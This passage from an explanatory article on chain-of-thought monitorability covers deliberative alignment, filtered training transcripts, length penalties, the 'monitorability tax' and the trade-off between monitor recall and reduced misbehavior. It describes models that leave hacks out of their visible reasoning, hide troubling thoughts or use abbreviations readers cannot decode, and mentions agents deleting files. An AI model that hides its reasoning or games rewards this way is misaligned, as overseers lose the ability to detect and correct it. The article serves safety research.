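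Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until humans could no longer follow the models' reasoning at all. They were not necessarily worried that the loops had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

### Training the reasoning on purpose

Some developers deliberately shape the reasoning. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model first trains on examples in which a model recalls the developer's safety policy and applies it to the user's request in its reasoning. Reinforcement learning then uses a grader that checks the answer against the policy without seeing the reasoning, so that the model isn't rewarded for reasoning that looks compliant.

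This is safer than OpenAI's monitor penalty, because imitating an example doesn't reward the model for finding a hack that it leaves out of its reasoning. Reasoning about the policy should also help the model follow it, so the training mostly supports the desired behavior. A reader responding to Redwood's review worried that training on selected reasoning could still teach a model that its reasoning ought to look nice. The model might then leave out a troubling thought it would otherwise have written, even though none of the examples concealed anything.

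Anthropic's second exception to its policy carries a similar risk. Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models for supervised fine-tuning, and a filter with access to the reasoning screened some of them. If the filter removes transcripts with openly bad reasoning, the new model has fewer examples of such openness to imitate. Anthropic says those earlier models learned partly from still older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to minimize harmful content in their reasoning. A developer who hides the reasoning from every grader today may therefore still be training on transcripts shaped by earlier pressure on the reasoning.

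Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that such indirect effects matter more than the accidents. He thinks Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, mainly because Anthropic's models don't strongly distinguish between thinking and answering. Training them to give presentable answers could then make their thinking presentable too. This is a guess, but if he is right, fixing the graders would leave most of the pressure on the chain of thought in place.

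### Cost, length and presentation

Developers also have a commercial reason to shorten a model's reasoning, because longer reasoning costs more to produce. But longer reasoning also tends to be easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons at length can match the performance of a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing to do this, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A developer competing on price has an incentive to avoid that extra computing.

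The most direct way to save money is to penalize long reasoning during training. A rule against showing the reasoning to graders might not prevent such a penalty, since a program can count tokens without evaluating their content. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty could make a model skip important steps. On Google DeepMind's coin-flip task, a length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that readers couldn't reliably decode.

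OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning at the scale of its frontier runs did not meaningfully reduce monitorability on average. But on some tasks that required little reasoning, the reasoning got shorter during training and monitorability fell. A developer who tracks only the average could miss this drop.

Presentation is easier to reconcile with monitoring, since a separate summarizer can give users tidy text. Hiding the raw reasoning also protects it from competitors. In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI treats protecting exact reasoning traces as a safety matter too. In this respect commercial secrecy helps preserve monitorability, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the reasoning is still informative.

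### Should developers accept some pressure?

The best argument for accepting some pressure is that monitoring is only one way to prevent harm. If supervising the reasoning makes a model much less likely to misbehave, slightly worse monitoring may be acceptable. Korbak and colleagues also warn that an unconditional commitment to preserve today's chain of thought could lead researchers to miss such methods.

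Whether supervising the reasoning is worthwhile depends on how much it weakens detection. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of attempts and a monitor catches 95% of those cases, which leaves 50 undetected cases in 100,000 attempts. If supervision halves the misbehavior but the monitor then catches only 85% of it, undetected cases rise to 75. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% for undetected cases to fall below 50. A developer might accept a somewhat lower rate if even detected cases do harm, as when an agent deletes files before anyone can stop it.

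The developer has to know the monitor's recall after training for the kinds of misbehavior that matter most, but a production run rarely offers an independent count of cheating like the one in OpenAI's experiment. A strict rule that keeps reasoning out of graders' inputs removes the need to estimate recall. It is also easier to audit, since a developer can test whether an input contains the reasoning without deciding how much damage is acceptable.

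Keeping graders away from the reasoning isn't enough to keep it informative, and Redwood thinks outside activists and company staff would be mistaken to focus too heavily on this rule. Training on old models' outputs and the spillover from training answers may both matter more than a small amount of accidental grading, but neither is a reason to add direct pressure on the reasoning. I think the case for the rule is stronger for frontier models that also receive an outcome reward. Exceptions are easier to justify when there is no outcome reward that a hidden hack could earn, as in the imitation stage of deliberative alignment.

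A developer that follows the rule may still lose business to one that doesn't, especially if the competitor also adopts cheaper architectures that write down less of their reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI goes no further with such designs, "others might". He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industrywide standard for monitorability.
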